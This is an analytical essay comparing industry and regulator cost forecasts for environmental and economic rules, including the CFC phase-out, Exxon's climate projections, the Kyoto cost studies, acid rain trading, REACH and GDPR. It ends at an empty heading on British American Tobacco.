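In 1985 British scientists discovered that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring. No one had predicted this "hole", and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to test how rising CFC production would affect ozone. In almost every scenario, it caused significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not grow, and in September the company publicly supported a worldwide limit.

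A year later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 an international scientific panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. DuPont decided within a week to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

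DuPont told Congress in 2007 that it had responded to "the rapid advances in the science" and developed alternative products. This explanation fits its 1988 decision better than its 1986 one. In September 1986, DuPont still maintained that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and that scientists might need decades to resolve the main uncertainties. After treating uncertainty as a reason to wait for more than ten years, the company now treated it as a reason to act, concluding that it "would be prudent to limit" emissions in the meantime. It reasonably pointed out that world production had returned to its 1974 level and was rising, and that all the models predicted serious damage if rapid growth continued.

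Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money. Ordinary CFCs had earned poor profits since the late 1970s, whereas DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so only a few large chemical companies would compete. Users could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the price of the products that contained them. If a $600 refrigerator holds $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price rise adds $18, or 3 per cent. But nobody would pay ten times as much voluntarily, so the producers needed governments to create the market.

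The company's Dwight Bedsole testified that nobody discussed the financial effect of the 1988 decision in the week it was made. That may be true, since managers had considered the potential business in substitutes two years earlier. The decision was still a gamble. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that replacements for key uses were at least five years away and that rivals in Japan and elsewhere were working on their own.

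Fear of unequal rules explains the timing. In 1986, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Both Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. After its experience with aerosols, DuPont did not want to face limits that its European competitors escaped. It preferred a weaker treaty that applied to everyone, and supported the Montreal Protocol only once US officials could assure it that the Europeans would gain no advantage.

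Liability is the explanation with the least evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention the risk of lawsuits, and a skin cancer patient would have struggled to prove that one company's CFCs, mixed with other producers' in the upper atmosphere, had caused a particular tumour. Still, a company that expanded its sales after its own scientists had predicted harm would have made an attractive defendant. The company's old promise to stop production probably mattered more than liability, because anyone could quote it.

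These explanations fit together fairly well. The ozone hole made strict American rules likely, and that prospect made a treaty attractive to DuPont, which expected to profit from the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe's account contains no sign that DuPont's scientists privately accepted the danger while the company denied it, but the account relies on the company's cooperation and may omit such evidence.

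### What the CFC phase-out cost

The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost of the CFC phase-out at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide, in 1990 prices. DuPont's 1975 figure of $8 billion, or about $19 billion in 1990 prices, measured the size of the CFC-using industries, so it was not a failed forecast of the cost of a ban. But anyone who read it that way would have overestimated the US cost nearly tenfold.

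*The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that criticised the phase-out, predicted a higher cost for American cooling and refrigeration, of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. That is $4.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year, roughly two to five times the Academies' figure. The institute warned that manufacturers were hurrying untested equipment into use and that it would break down more often. It also thought the phase-out might be the most expensive environmental measure yet. A DuPont employee likewise called the economic costs high in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*.

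Electricity savings offset some of the cost. According to the EPA page *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, by 2000 owners had converted or replaced 45 per cent of the large chillers that cool buildings, and the newer machines saved them $480 million a year in electricity. That figure leaves out what the machines cost, and owners would have replaced some of the old ones anyway. Resources for the Future's *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* concluded that countries had cut CFC use substantially "with limited economic disruption".

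The benefits appear to have been much larger than any of these costs. The EPA estimated that each dollar spent on ozone protection in the United States yields $20 in health benefits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *a(broad) perspective*. The agency was judging its own rules and counted benefits as far ahead as 2165. Even if it overestimated the ratio tenfold, the benefits would be twice the costs.

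DuPont was also wrong about its own market. Electronics companies expected a ban, and instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. This took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont fought these limits with familiar arguments. It told Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready, and asserted that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment.

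### The Global Climate Coalition and Exxon's projections

Fossil fuel companies and their allies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after the United Nations established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review climate research. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main US trade association, helped create the coalition, and API executive William O'Keefe later chaired it. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta 2021) recounts that in 1996 the coalition attacked the IPCC's credibility after the panel reported that scientists had detected human-caused warming. In 1997 the coalition claimed that there was "no convincing evidence" that further increases in greenhouse gases would significantly affect the climate, and that scientists had not met the "burden of proof".

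O'Keefe went further in the *Washington Post* that year. He wrote that the IPCC had clearly stated in its latest report that scientists could not yet distinguish any human influence on the climate. The panel had reported the opposite, which anyone could confirm by reading the report, without access to internal documents.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific articles by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists. Twelve of these texts, dated from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperature. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside researchers.

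Supran and colleagues compared each projection with observed temperatures up to 2019. They first compared the rate of warming per decade. A good climate model can fail that test if its users misjudge how much coal and oil people will burn, so the researchers also compared the warming with the extra heat that the added gases trapped. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because some graphs contained several scenarios, they counted the results in two ways.

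| | Rate of warming | Warming relative to heat trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate projections, out of 16 | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Accurate graphs and tables, out of 12 | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Academic and government scientists had projected 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error from predicting no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a model projects 0.15°C, the model's error is a quarter as large, so it scores 75 per cent. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 to 75 per cent. The climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 28 and 81 per cent, depending on the scenario and the measure.

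A projection with wide error bars passes the accuracy test more easily than one without them. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero on one measure. Nobody could have known in 1982 that the models would prove so accurate. Five of the twelve documents were published scientific papers, so the company did not keep all of this work secret. ExxonMobil replied, in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, that its understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community".

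That reply is reasonable for the early years. Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, so a manager could honestly say in 1990 that nobody had detected it. It does not excuse what the company's leaders said later. A 1988 internal memorandum had recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1996 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, called the effect of fossil fuels on climate an "unproved theory", although none of the company's scientists had suggested that warming would not happen. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that the principal causes of climate change were still uncertain. In 2015 he added that the models were not good enough to distinguish the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide from those of 450. A 1982 Exxon briefing, circulated widely among its managers, had projected a difference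 of 1.3°C.

Even this record does not prove what Raymond or Tillerson privately believed, because an executive may distrust his own scientists. It is still the clearest contradiction between internal knowledge and public claims outside the tobacco industry's archive. According to the publication record for Supran and colleagues, two of the three researchers had advised on lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped to pay for the work. But their method could have produced an unwelcome answer, since Exxon's projections would have scored low if they had been poor.

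### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

On 25 July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted on what it would accept there. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its two leading sponsors, set two conditions for signing any climate treaty:

1. If the treaty required industrialised countries to limit their emissions, it must also set new, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period.
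2. The treaty must not cause serious harm to the US economy.

The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution was not binding, but its first condition in effect rejected the Kyoto treaty in advance, because governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the treaty would place no new commitments on developing countries. One senator complained in the Congressional Record that even the chief American negotiator, Timothy Wirth, thought Kyoto was very unlikely to include them.

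The second condition made cost forecasts very important. Senators did not define "serious harm". They asked for a detailed analysis of what any treaty would cost the United States, but not of how much damage from climate change it would prevent.

The resolution criticised the exemption of developing countries as inconsistent with "the need for global action on climate change", and it did not cast doubt on climate science. This alarmed some opponents of the treaty. In August 1997 the Competitive Enterprise Institute's memorandum *Seizing the High Ground* warned them that demanding emissions cuts from everyone made sense only if warming was a serious threat and governments ought to act together, and that by making this demand they were conceding the main point.

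The objection about developing countries was fair, although it also suited the oil companies. If only rich countries limit emissions, some factories may move abroad and a rival country may gain, while the atmosphere benefits less. The Senate expected developing countries to emit more than the United States and the other industrialised democracies as early as 2015, and China alone overtook the United States in the mid-2000s. Poor countries could fairly reply that rich ones had emitted most of the greenhouse gases people had already added to the air. The Montreal Protocol had solved the same problem by giving developing countries ten more years to comply, and later a fund to help them pay. The Kyoto Protocol set no deadline for developing countries to limit their emissions.

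The resolution passed 95 to 0, with votes from senators of both parties, some from coal-producing states and some who favoured action on climate. Industry lobbying alone cannot explain that result.

### The economists at Charles River Associates

When he introduced the resolution, Senator Chuck Hagel cited a cost estimate from Charles River Associates, which he called "a leading economic modeling firm". He did not mention that the API had paid for the study. The historian Franta traced the work of the firm and its economists through more than two decades of American climate policy.

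The API first commissioned the firm's David Montgomery, who had worked at the Congressional Budget Office and the government's energy statistics agency, in 1991. He estimated that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent would require a tax of $200 a ton and would reduce national output by 1.7 per cent in 2020. In 1992 O'Keefe cited the firm in a letter to the *New York Times*, but said the loss would come in the late 1990s and put it at 2 per cent. He described the firm as "an economics research organization" and did not say who had paid it.

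In 1993 Montgomery, now at another consultancy, predicted that President Clinton's proposed energy tax would eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs. The API and others used his report in a multimillion-dollar campaign that threatened the re-election of Democratic senators in swing states, and the tax failed in the Senate.

For the Kyoto negotiations, Montgomery worked with Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford. In 1997 they predicted that emissions limits would reduce US output by $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030. Hagel told the Senate that the treaty would reduce economic growth "by one percent a year", rising to three per cent. This confuses the size of the economy with its growth rate. The $105 billion was a little more than 1 per cent of the whole economy at the time, so they were predicting that the economy in 2010 would be about 1 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.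 If growth were one percentage point lower every year for 20 years, the economy would be about 18 per cent smaller by the end.

The predicted job losses also varied with the speaker. The president of the National Association of Manufacturers, who cited the firm's report, put the loss at 250,000 jobs, and O'Keefe put it at 200,000 to 500,000. The following year, Senator Mike Enzi said 3.1 million jobs would be lost by 2010, citing Charles River Associates.

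Governments still reached an agreement in Kyoto in December 1997. The API then commissioned a new cost estimate of $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure. Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate, and Bush withdrew from it in 2001, citing its cost. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he cited a figure of 6.5 million lost jobs from a report by a team that included Montgomery and Bernstein, who by then worked for another firm. The American Council for Capital Formation, a lobby group opposed to regulation, had paid for the report.

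Franta found that the firm acknowledged the API's funding in its 1991 report, but that the letters, advertisements and speeches quoting the firm's work often left this out. The oil company Mobil, an API member, promoted the 1997 study in a *New York Times* advertisement without mentioning the API. Montgomery insisted that his work was independent and would stand up to peer review. Bernstein told Franta in a 2017 interview that he still believed the cost analyses were sound. He regretted that they covered only part of the problem and objected to others using them to argue for doing nothing.

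Franta argues that the firm played a key role in defeating American climate policy. His evidence shows that opponents constantly quoted the firm's figures, but a legislator from an oil state may quote a number to support a vote he would have cast anyway. Franta discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate litigation, to which his findings may be relevant.

### How assumptions produce a high cost

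The economists assumed the economy was already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to shrink it. They put no monetary value on the warming or air pollution that a treaty would prevent. They assumed most of the cuts would come from using less energy. Their model allowed a switch to a clean source once energy became expensive enough, but that source permanently cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in the more optimistic case.

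A simple calculation shows how much such choices matter. Suppose a country must cut its emissions by 500 million tonnes a year by 2030. The first tonne costs almost nothing to avoid, and the cost rises steadily to $20 for the last one. The average is therefore $10 a tonne, and the total is $5 billion a year. If each tonne would have done $30 of damage, the country prevents $15 billion of damage a year and gains a net $10 billion.

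Now an economist leaves out the avoided damage. She then assumes that factories and drivers have few substitutes for fossil fuel, which triples the cost of the last tonne from $20 to $60. Finally, she holds technology fixed at today's level, which doubles the cost to $120 because better technology would have halved it by 2030.

| Assumptions | Cost of the last tonne | Total cost per year | Damage counted | Reported result |
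|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effects included | $20 | $5 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion gain |
| Leave out avoided damage | $20 | $5 billion | None | $5 billion loss |
| Also assume few substitutes | $60 | $15 billion | None | $15 billion loss |
| Also hold technology fixed | $120 | $30 billion | None | $30 billion loss |

The policy is the same in every row. Nobody has falsified any data, and an economist could defend each assumption if she stated it clearly. Leaving out the damage turns a gain into a loss, and the other two assumptions make the loss six times larger.

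The same method can make a policy look better than it is. If the damage were only $5 a tonne, the policy would cost $5 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of damage, a net loss even with cheap substitutes. An advocate of the policy could hide that loss by raising the damage estimate or assuming a technical breakthrough.

Predicting technology in 1997 was difficult, and many forecasters without oil industry funding also failed to foresee how cheap solar and wind power would become. Forecasts of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide had also proved too high. The fault in the Kyoto study was to assume that clean energy would always cost four to six times as much as fossil fuel. Montgomery nevertheless told Congress in 1997 that his figure was a lower bound and that all the uncertainties were on the high side.

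### What other economists found

Economists with other sponsors also predicted real costs. In 1991 the Department of Energy estimated that a 20 per cent cut in emissions would require a tax of $500 a ton, well above the $200 that Montgomery calculated for the oil industry. The department was not neutral, because the Bush administration opposed such a cut. But the Clinton administration, which wanted a treaty, also predicted a cost, of about $10 billion a year. Its figure was low partly because it assumed that American companies could buy cheap emission cuts abroad, including in developing countries, and nobody knew whether they could.

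Bernstein points out that his group's work resembled that of mainstream modellers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Fossil fuel companies also helped fund the MIT and Stanford groups, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it first appears. However, the idea that limiting emissions costs something follows from ordinary economics if people are already using the cheapest energy available, and did not come from the API.

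The Yale economist William Nordhaus was not very worried about warming, and his 1992 model predicted fairly mild damage. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that he still proposed a global carbon tax. Economists disagreed mainly about the size of the cost and how it compared with the damage. The Kyoto forecasts for the United States can never be tested as the CFC forecasts were, because the country did not join the treaty.

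### Why the two treaties fared differently

Sunstein attributes the different results to how Americans perceived each treaty's costs and benefits. They thought Montreal would protect them from skin cancer at a modest cost, while Kyoto would cost a lot for uncertain benefits. The explanation fits, but perceptions of Kyoto's cost depended partly on studies that the oil industry had commissioned. Magraw (2008), the president of an environmental law centre, objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more human activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more people would have to do to address it. Kyoto would probably have looked much more expensive than Montreal even in a completely honest debate.

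National attitudes to treaties do not explain the difference. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note Sunstein's observation that Britain did the opposite of the United States, hesitating over limits on CFCs but supporting limits on greenhouse gases. Britain's chemical industry was still selling CFCs for aerosols after its American rivals had lost that market.

An important difference between the two industries was what they could expect to sell after regulation. Fewer than half a dozen large chemical companies dominated the CFC business, and they hoped to earn more from the replacements. Oil companies had no replacement for petrol that they could expect to be more profitable. Raymond, who also chaired the API, called climate treaties and policies "the greatest long-term threat to our industry".

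The two industries also faced different domestic alternatives to a treaty. DuPont supported a binding treaty when it expected the EPA to impose stricter rules. The oil companies had watched the Senate drop Clinton's energy tax and had little reason to expect a strict domestic law. After Kyoto, the API proposed voluntary action in place of the treaty, and in 2002 Bush announced a voluntary programme that aimed only to slow the growth of emissions.

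## Predicted and measured costs: power plants, chemicals and data protection

Other disputed rules, unlike the Kyoto limits in the United States, took effect, and researchers later measured what some of them cost. The highest industry cost forecasts for American power plants were far too high, and Germany did not lose jobs on the scale its industry federation predicted from an EU chemicals law. But Europe's data protection law seems to have hurt new apps and young companies, although economists disagree about how much.

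### Acid rain and the price of a permit

Power plants that burn high-sulphur coal emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped the industry's total emissions and created tradable permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. A company that can clean its smoke cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, so the price of a permit roughly equals the cost of avoiding one more ton.

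Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and $150 by early 1999, according to Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. The White House claimed that the programme had cut emissions for less than a tenth of the predicted price. Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine for power companies, objected that the first forecasts for the complete programme were only $225 to $500 a ton. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought the fairest comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125, so the usual forecast was about twice the price. Supporters of the programme exaggerated its success by quoting the industry's most extreme figure.

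The consultancy ICF produced the 1990 study most relevant to the vote in Congress. Its forecasts were much closer to the later estimates than the industry's figure of $1,500 was.

| | ICF's forecast in 1990 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, total cost per year | $450–860 million | $726–832 million |
| First phase, cost of the last ton | $199–226 | $180 |
| Second phase, total cost per year | $1.6–5.3 billion | $1.0–1.8 billion |
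| Second phase, cost of the last ton | $564–740 | $276–498 |

The later estimates for the second phase are also forecasts, because economists made them before that phase began in 2000. The first phase cost about as much as ICF predicted, even though permits were cheap. Many companies had built expensive scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, and cut their emissions by more than the law required, which left them with spare permits. They still had to pay for the scrubbers.

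Removing the last ton of sulphur dioxide cost less than expected partly because scrubbers captured about 95 per cent of the gas, when forecasters had assumed 80 to 85 per cent. Engineers also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 per cent low-sulphur coal, rather than the 5 per cent forecasters had assumed. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the programme's low cost to the earlier deregulation of the railways, which unexpectedly made this coal cheap to transport. Deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons without the law, so the programme also achieved less than it appeared to.

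Permit prices were low at first but later rose. Electricity Forum's *Cost of buying sulfur dioxide allowances rises sharply* reported trades at around $700 a ton. Court decisions and new regulations later caused the market to collapse. Comparing the forecasts with actual prices can therefore give very different results depending on the year chosen.

### REACH and 1.7 million German jobs

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to provide safety data for the substances they sell, including those already in use. When the law was still a proposal, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) commissioned a study of it from Arthur D. Little, the consultancy that had calculated for Philip Morris how much the Czech treasury gained from smoking. The results, which appeared in late 2002, predicted that Germany could lose more than 6% of its GDP (Chemical Week, *White Paper May Erase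 More than 6% of Germany's GDP*, 2002) and up to 1.7 million jobs (Financial Times, *Germany fears loss of up to 1.7m jobs*, 2002).

The German chemical industry employed fewer than half a million people, so most of the 1.7 million jobs had to be in other industries. The consultants expected REACH to raise manufacturing costs and reduce investment, exports and innovation. Such forecasts depend heavily on how easily customers can replace a chemical that its maker withdraws. For example, a manufacturer might stop selling a pigment to avoid paying €100,000 for safety tests. If paint makers then have to abandon products worth €50 million a year, the annual loss of output is 500 times the cost of the tests. If they can switch to another pigment for an extra €50,000 a year, the effect is small.

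A paper from the German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, called for a wider enquiry that also counted the innovation REACH might encourage, new patterns of demand and the law's economic benefits. *Der Streit der Gutachter* (2003) reports that the European Commission expected indirect costs of €14 billion to €26 billion for all EU users of chemicals up to 2020. By comparison, six per cent of German output was about €130 billion a year.

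Another Arthur D. Little study, completed in 2004, predicted a 2.9 per cent loss of GDP and a 24.7 per cent loss of production. The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned it, according to CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation, hears Parliament committee*. When a Green member complained that the study was not new, the firm's Ralf Baron replied that the work was completely independent but partly extrapolated from the German study, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Euro Parliament unveils REACH study* (2004). *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) describes an official Arthur D. Little assessment for the Commission's research department that used the same parameters and methods as the firm's work for German industry. The assessment's estimate of the cost to industry was 300 to 600 times the Commission's lowest estimate.

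Supporters of REACH also commissioned research. The Nordic Council of Ministers paid for a study at Tufts University, which put the cost at 0.06 per cent of chemical companies' revenue, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *REACH impact claims overblown, says Tufts study* (2004). Sweden's environment minister presented the costs as "moderate and manageable". The environmental news site edie reports that the Tufts researchers expected testing to cost €3.5 billion over 11 years, more than 50 per cent above the Commission's estimate, which suggests they were not simply looking for the lowest number. But they put indirect costs at about €5.3 billion, one and a half times the testing cost and well below the Commission's earlier range. The German environment ministry funded a broader study, Fraunhofer ISI and Oekopol's *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy* (2004), which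 covered health and the environment as well as competitiveness.

The chemical industry also cast doubt on the evidence of harm. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory says legislators heard constant warnings of massive job losses, and a claim that there was "little direct evidence of widespread ill health or ecosystem damage" from man-made chemicals.

About 40 million people worked in Germany in 2007, when REACH came into force, and about 45 million did in 2019. REACH could still have destroyed some jobs, but if it had destroyed 1.7 million, employment would otherwise have grown by 6.7 million, or about a sixth, which is hard to believe. The consultants had assessed a draft of REACH that industry lobbying later weakened, including its requirement to replace some of the most hazardous substances. BDI could therefore argue that its campaign had prevented part of the damage, but this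 would be more convincing if the consultants' figure had been closer to the other estimates.

### Data protection: apps and investment

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. The regulation requires companies to ask permission for many uses of personal data and to let people see, correct and erase what a company holds about them. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

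*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one, it estimated that in the long run GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third.

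The fall in new apps can matter more than the exit of existing ones. Suppose developers launch 1,000 apps a year and ten become popular. If they can predict which will succeed, a law that halves the launches removes only failures, and users lose little. If nobody can predict this, the law also removes about five of the ten successes.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps left because of GDPR. A control group is harder to find for apps than for smoking bans, because most apps in Google's store were available to Europeans. If Google had removed neglected apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after count would have included them among the apps lost to GDPR. The model's estimate of lost consumer surplus has the same weakness to the extent that it relies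 on these before-and-after changes.

Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not put a value on privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of their work, reports that the law did improve privacy by making apps less intrusive.

The evidence on investment does have a comparison group. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared funding for young technology firms in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. Their data on deals came from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. DCI, which funded the research, reported in a PR Newswire press release that the EU had 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month and that the average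 amount per deal fell by 33.8 per cent. Together, these figures imply that European firms received about half as much money as they otherwise would have.

MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that European investment stayed roughly flat between 2017 and 2018, rather than halving, while investment elsewhere rose by 50 per cent. If Europe and the United States each start with 100 deals a month, and the American figure rises to 135 while Europe's stays at 100, Europe has 26 per cent fewer deals than it would have had, assuming it would have matched American growth. Anything that lifted only American investment that year, such as a domestic boom, would therefore look like damage from GDPR.

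Investors who moved from Europe to the United States would distort the result further, just as smokers who drove to the next town would distort a restaurant study. If every deal that Europe lost went to America, both would have reached 117.5 without the law, and Europe's true loss would be 15 per cent. Europe would still have lost those deals because of the law, but the comparison would overstate the loss.

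Other results make it more likely that GDPR caused at least part of the fall. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects between the law's adoption and its start in 2018. The losses were greatest among firms that were newer, depended on data or sold to consumers, which one would expect a data protection law to affect most. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study by two of the same researchers and others, found that established American investors led or solely financed fewer European deals after GDPR.

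DCI's funding is a reason to look for independent confirmation, but the method was capable of finding no effect, and DCI conceded that the long-run effect was unclear. Others used the results less carefully. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reported a fall of more than 50 per cent and treated it as confirmation of earlier predictions. It relied on a working paper published only six months after the law took effect, and presented a comparison with other countries as a simple decline.

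### How accurate regulators' own forecasts are

Acid rain, REACH and GDPR attracted attention because people argued about them, so they are a poor sample of regulation in general. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson made a broader comparison in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), the published version of their 1999 paper. They compared cost estimates made before 28 rules took effect, most of them American environmental and workplace safety rules, with later measurements. In the 1999 version, they counted an estimate as accurate if the measured cost was within 25 per cent of it or inside the forecaster's own range of error.

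Estimates of total cost were too high in 14 of the 28 cases, too low in three, and accurate or unclear in the rest. But estimates of unit cost, such as the cost per ton of pollution avoided, were too low about as often as too high for the two main federal regulators, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

All of these estimates came from regulators. Harrington and colleagues deliberately left out industry forecasts, so their count does not show how much companies exaggerate. The few direct comparisons suggest that industry errs further in the same direction. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that the EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26 per cent below to 156 per cent above the reported amounts, and that the industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. When California set stricter emission limits for cars, a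 1994 industry estimate put the extra cost at $788 a car, while the regulator estimated $114. The regulator's later survey found an actual cost of $83, so the industry's estimate was more than nine times the measured cost. However, the regulator was checking its own forecast, and other analysts got different results by treating indirect costs differently.

Some of the regulators' forecasts illustrate how different the errors can be:

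| Rule | Forecast | Later estimate | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in factories, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million | A new process for removing the gas |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernised to meet foreign competition |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Forecasters overlooked an existing substitute |
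| Coke ovens at three steel firms, 1976 | $91 million | $5–7 million | Incomplete compliance |
| Platforms used on high-rise buildings, 1989 | Saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million | A slump in construction |

A long series of overestimates does not prove bias. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, points out that the distribution of compliance costs may be skewed. If four rules in five cost $5 million, the fifth costs $30 million, and nobody can tell which will be which, the right forecast for each rule is the average, $10 million. That forecast will be too high for four of the five rules, but the errors cancel out over all five.

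Skewed costs, however, should occasionally produce large underestimates. The two clear underestimates in the 1999 paper both concerned fairly small rules, and Harrington and colleagues found that overestimates were more common among the larger ones. With so few rules in their sample, they could still have missed a rare and very expensive mistake. They also worried that the sample contained too many market-based programmes, like the one for acid rain, for which forecasters nearly always overestimated unit costs.

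Later reviews have looked at benefits as well as costs. *Presume Much*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes 34 retrospective reviews by Resources for the Future of environmental rules or requirements. Among the 22 with benefit estimates, the forecast benefits were at least 25 per cent too high in ten cases, about right in six and too low in six. A rule that costs less than expected may therefore also achieve less than expected.

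### Why estimates run high, and when they run low

Forecasters usually estimate the cost of a rule using the technology that exists when the government proposes it. Once companies have to comply, they look for something cheaper. In the early 1970s, officials estimated that a strict limit on residues of the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers adopted simple precautions, and only three animals had to be destroyed.

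Delay can lower the eventual cost of complying with a rule. While the US government spent two years preparing its rule on CFCs, companies were searching hard for alternatives. If the government had imposed the same limits immediately, the industry's high forecast might have been more accurate.

Total costs can also fall below the forecast because some companies disobey the rule, even if complying costs more than expected. Suppose officials expect 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If the equipment costs $300,000 and half the plants do not install it, the total is $15 million. That is 25 per cent below the forecast, although each plant that complied paid 50 per cent more than expected.

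Governments often soften a rule between its first draft and final version. An earlier study of twelve EPA rules found cost-reducing changes in all of them. Harrington and colleagues believe that agencies often fail to update their estimates after late changes, although they had only anecdotal evidence for this. If a company predicts that a draft will cost $50 million and then persuades the regulator to drop half of it, the prediction isn't wrong just because the final rule costs $25 million.

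Companies also have strategic reasons to overstate their costs, and regulators rely on companies' data. But an honest engineer may also overestimate, quoting the price of standard equipment because there is no point in designing something cheaper for a rule that may never pass. Regulators sometimes estimate the maximum cost so that their rule will survive a lawsuit. If their estimate is too low, the industry complains and they correct it, but nobody has the same incentive to report an estimate that is too high.

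Companies sometimes have an incentive to understate the cost of a rule rather than overstate it. A company may do so if it expects the rule to hurt its rivals more. It may also do so if it faces a pollution fee, because regulators will set a lower fee if they think pollution is cheap to avoid.

Forecasts are too low when a substitute works worse than expected. In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. Potatoes accounted for about 15 per cent of the pesticide's use. The alternatives controlled potato pests so poorly that the spread of one virus may have caused more than $100 million in losses, and the EPA allowed aldicarb again in some places. Forecasters can also overlook products that a rule covers. The EPA's cost estimates for three hazardous waste rules left out items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, and later exempting them saved an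 estimated $200 million.

Most forecasts omit indirect costs, such as managers' time and investment that never happens. Some economy-wide models suggest that these costs make the long-run cost of regulation 30 to 50 per cent higher than direct spending, but nobody has tested such models against real outcomes. Industry has a fair complaint about this omission, because the investment losses that researchers attribute to GDPR would not appear in a count of companies' compliance spending.

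### British American Tobacco and EU impact assessment

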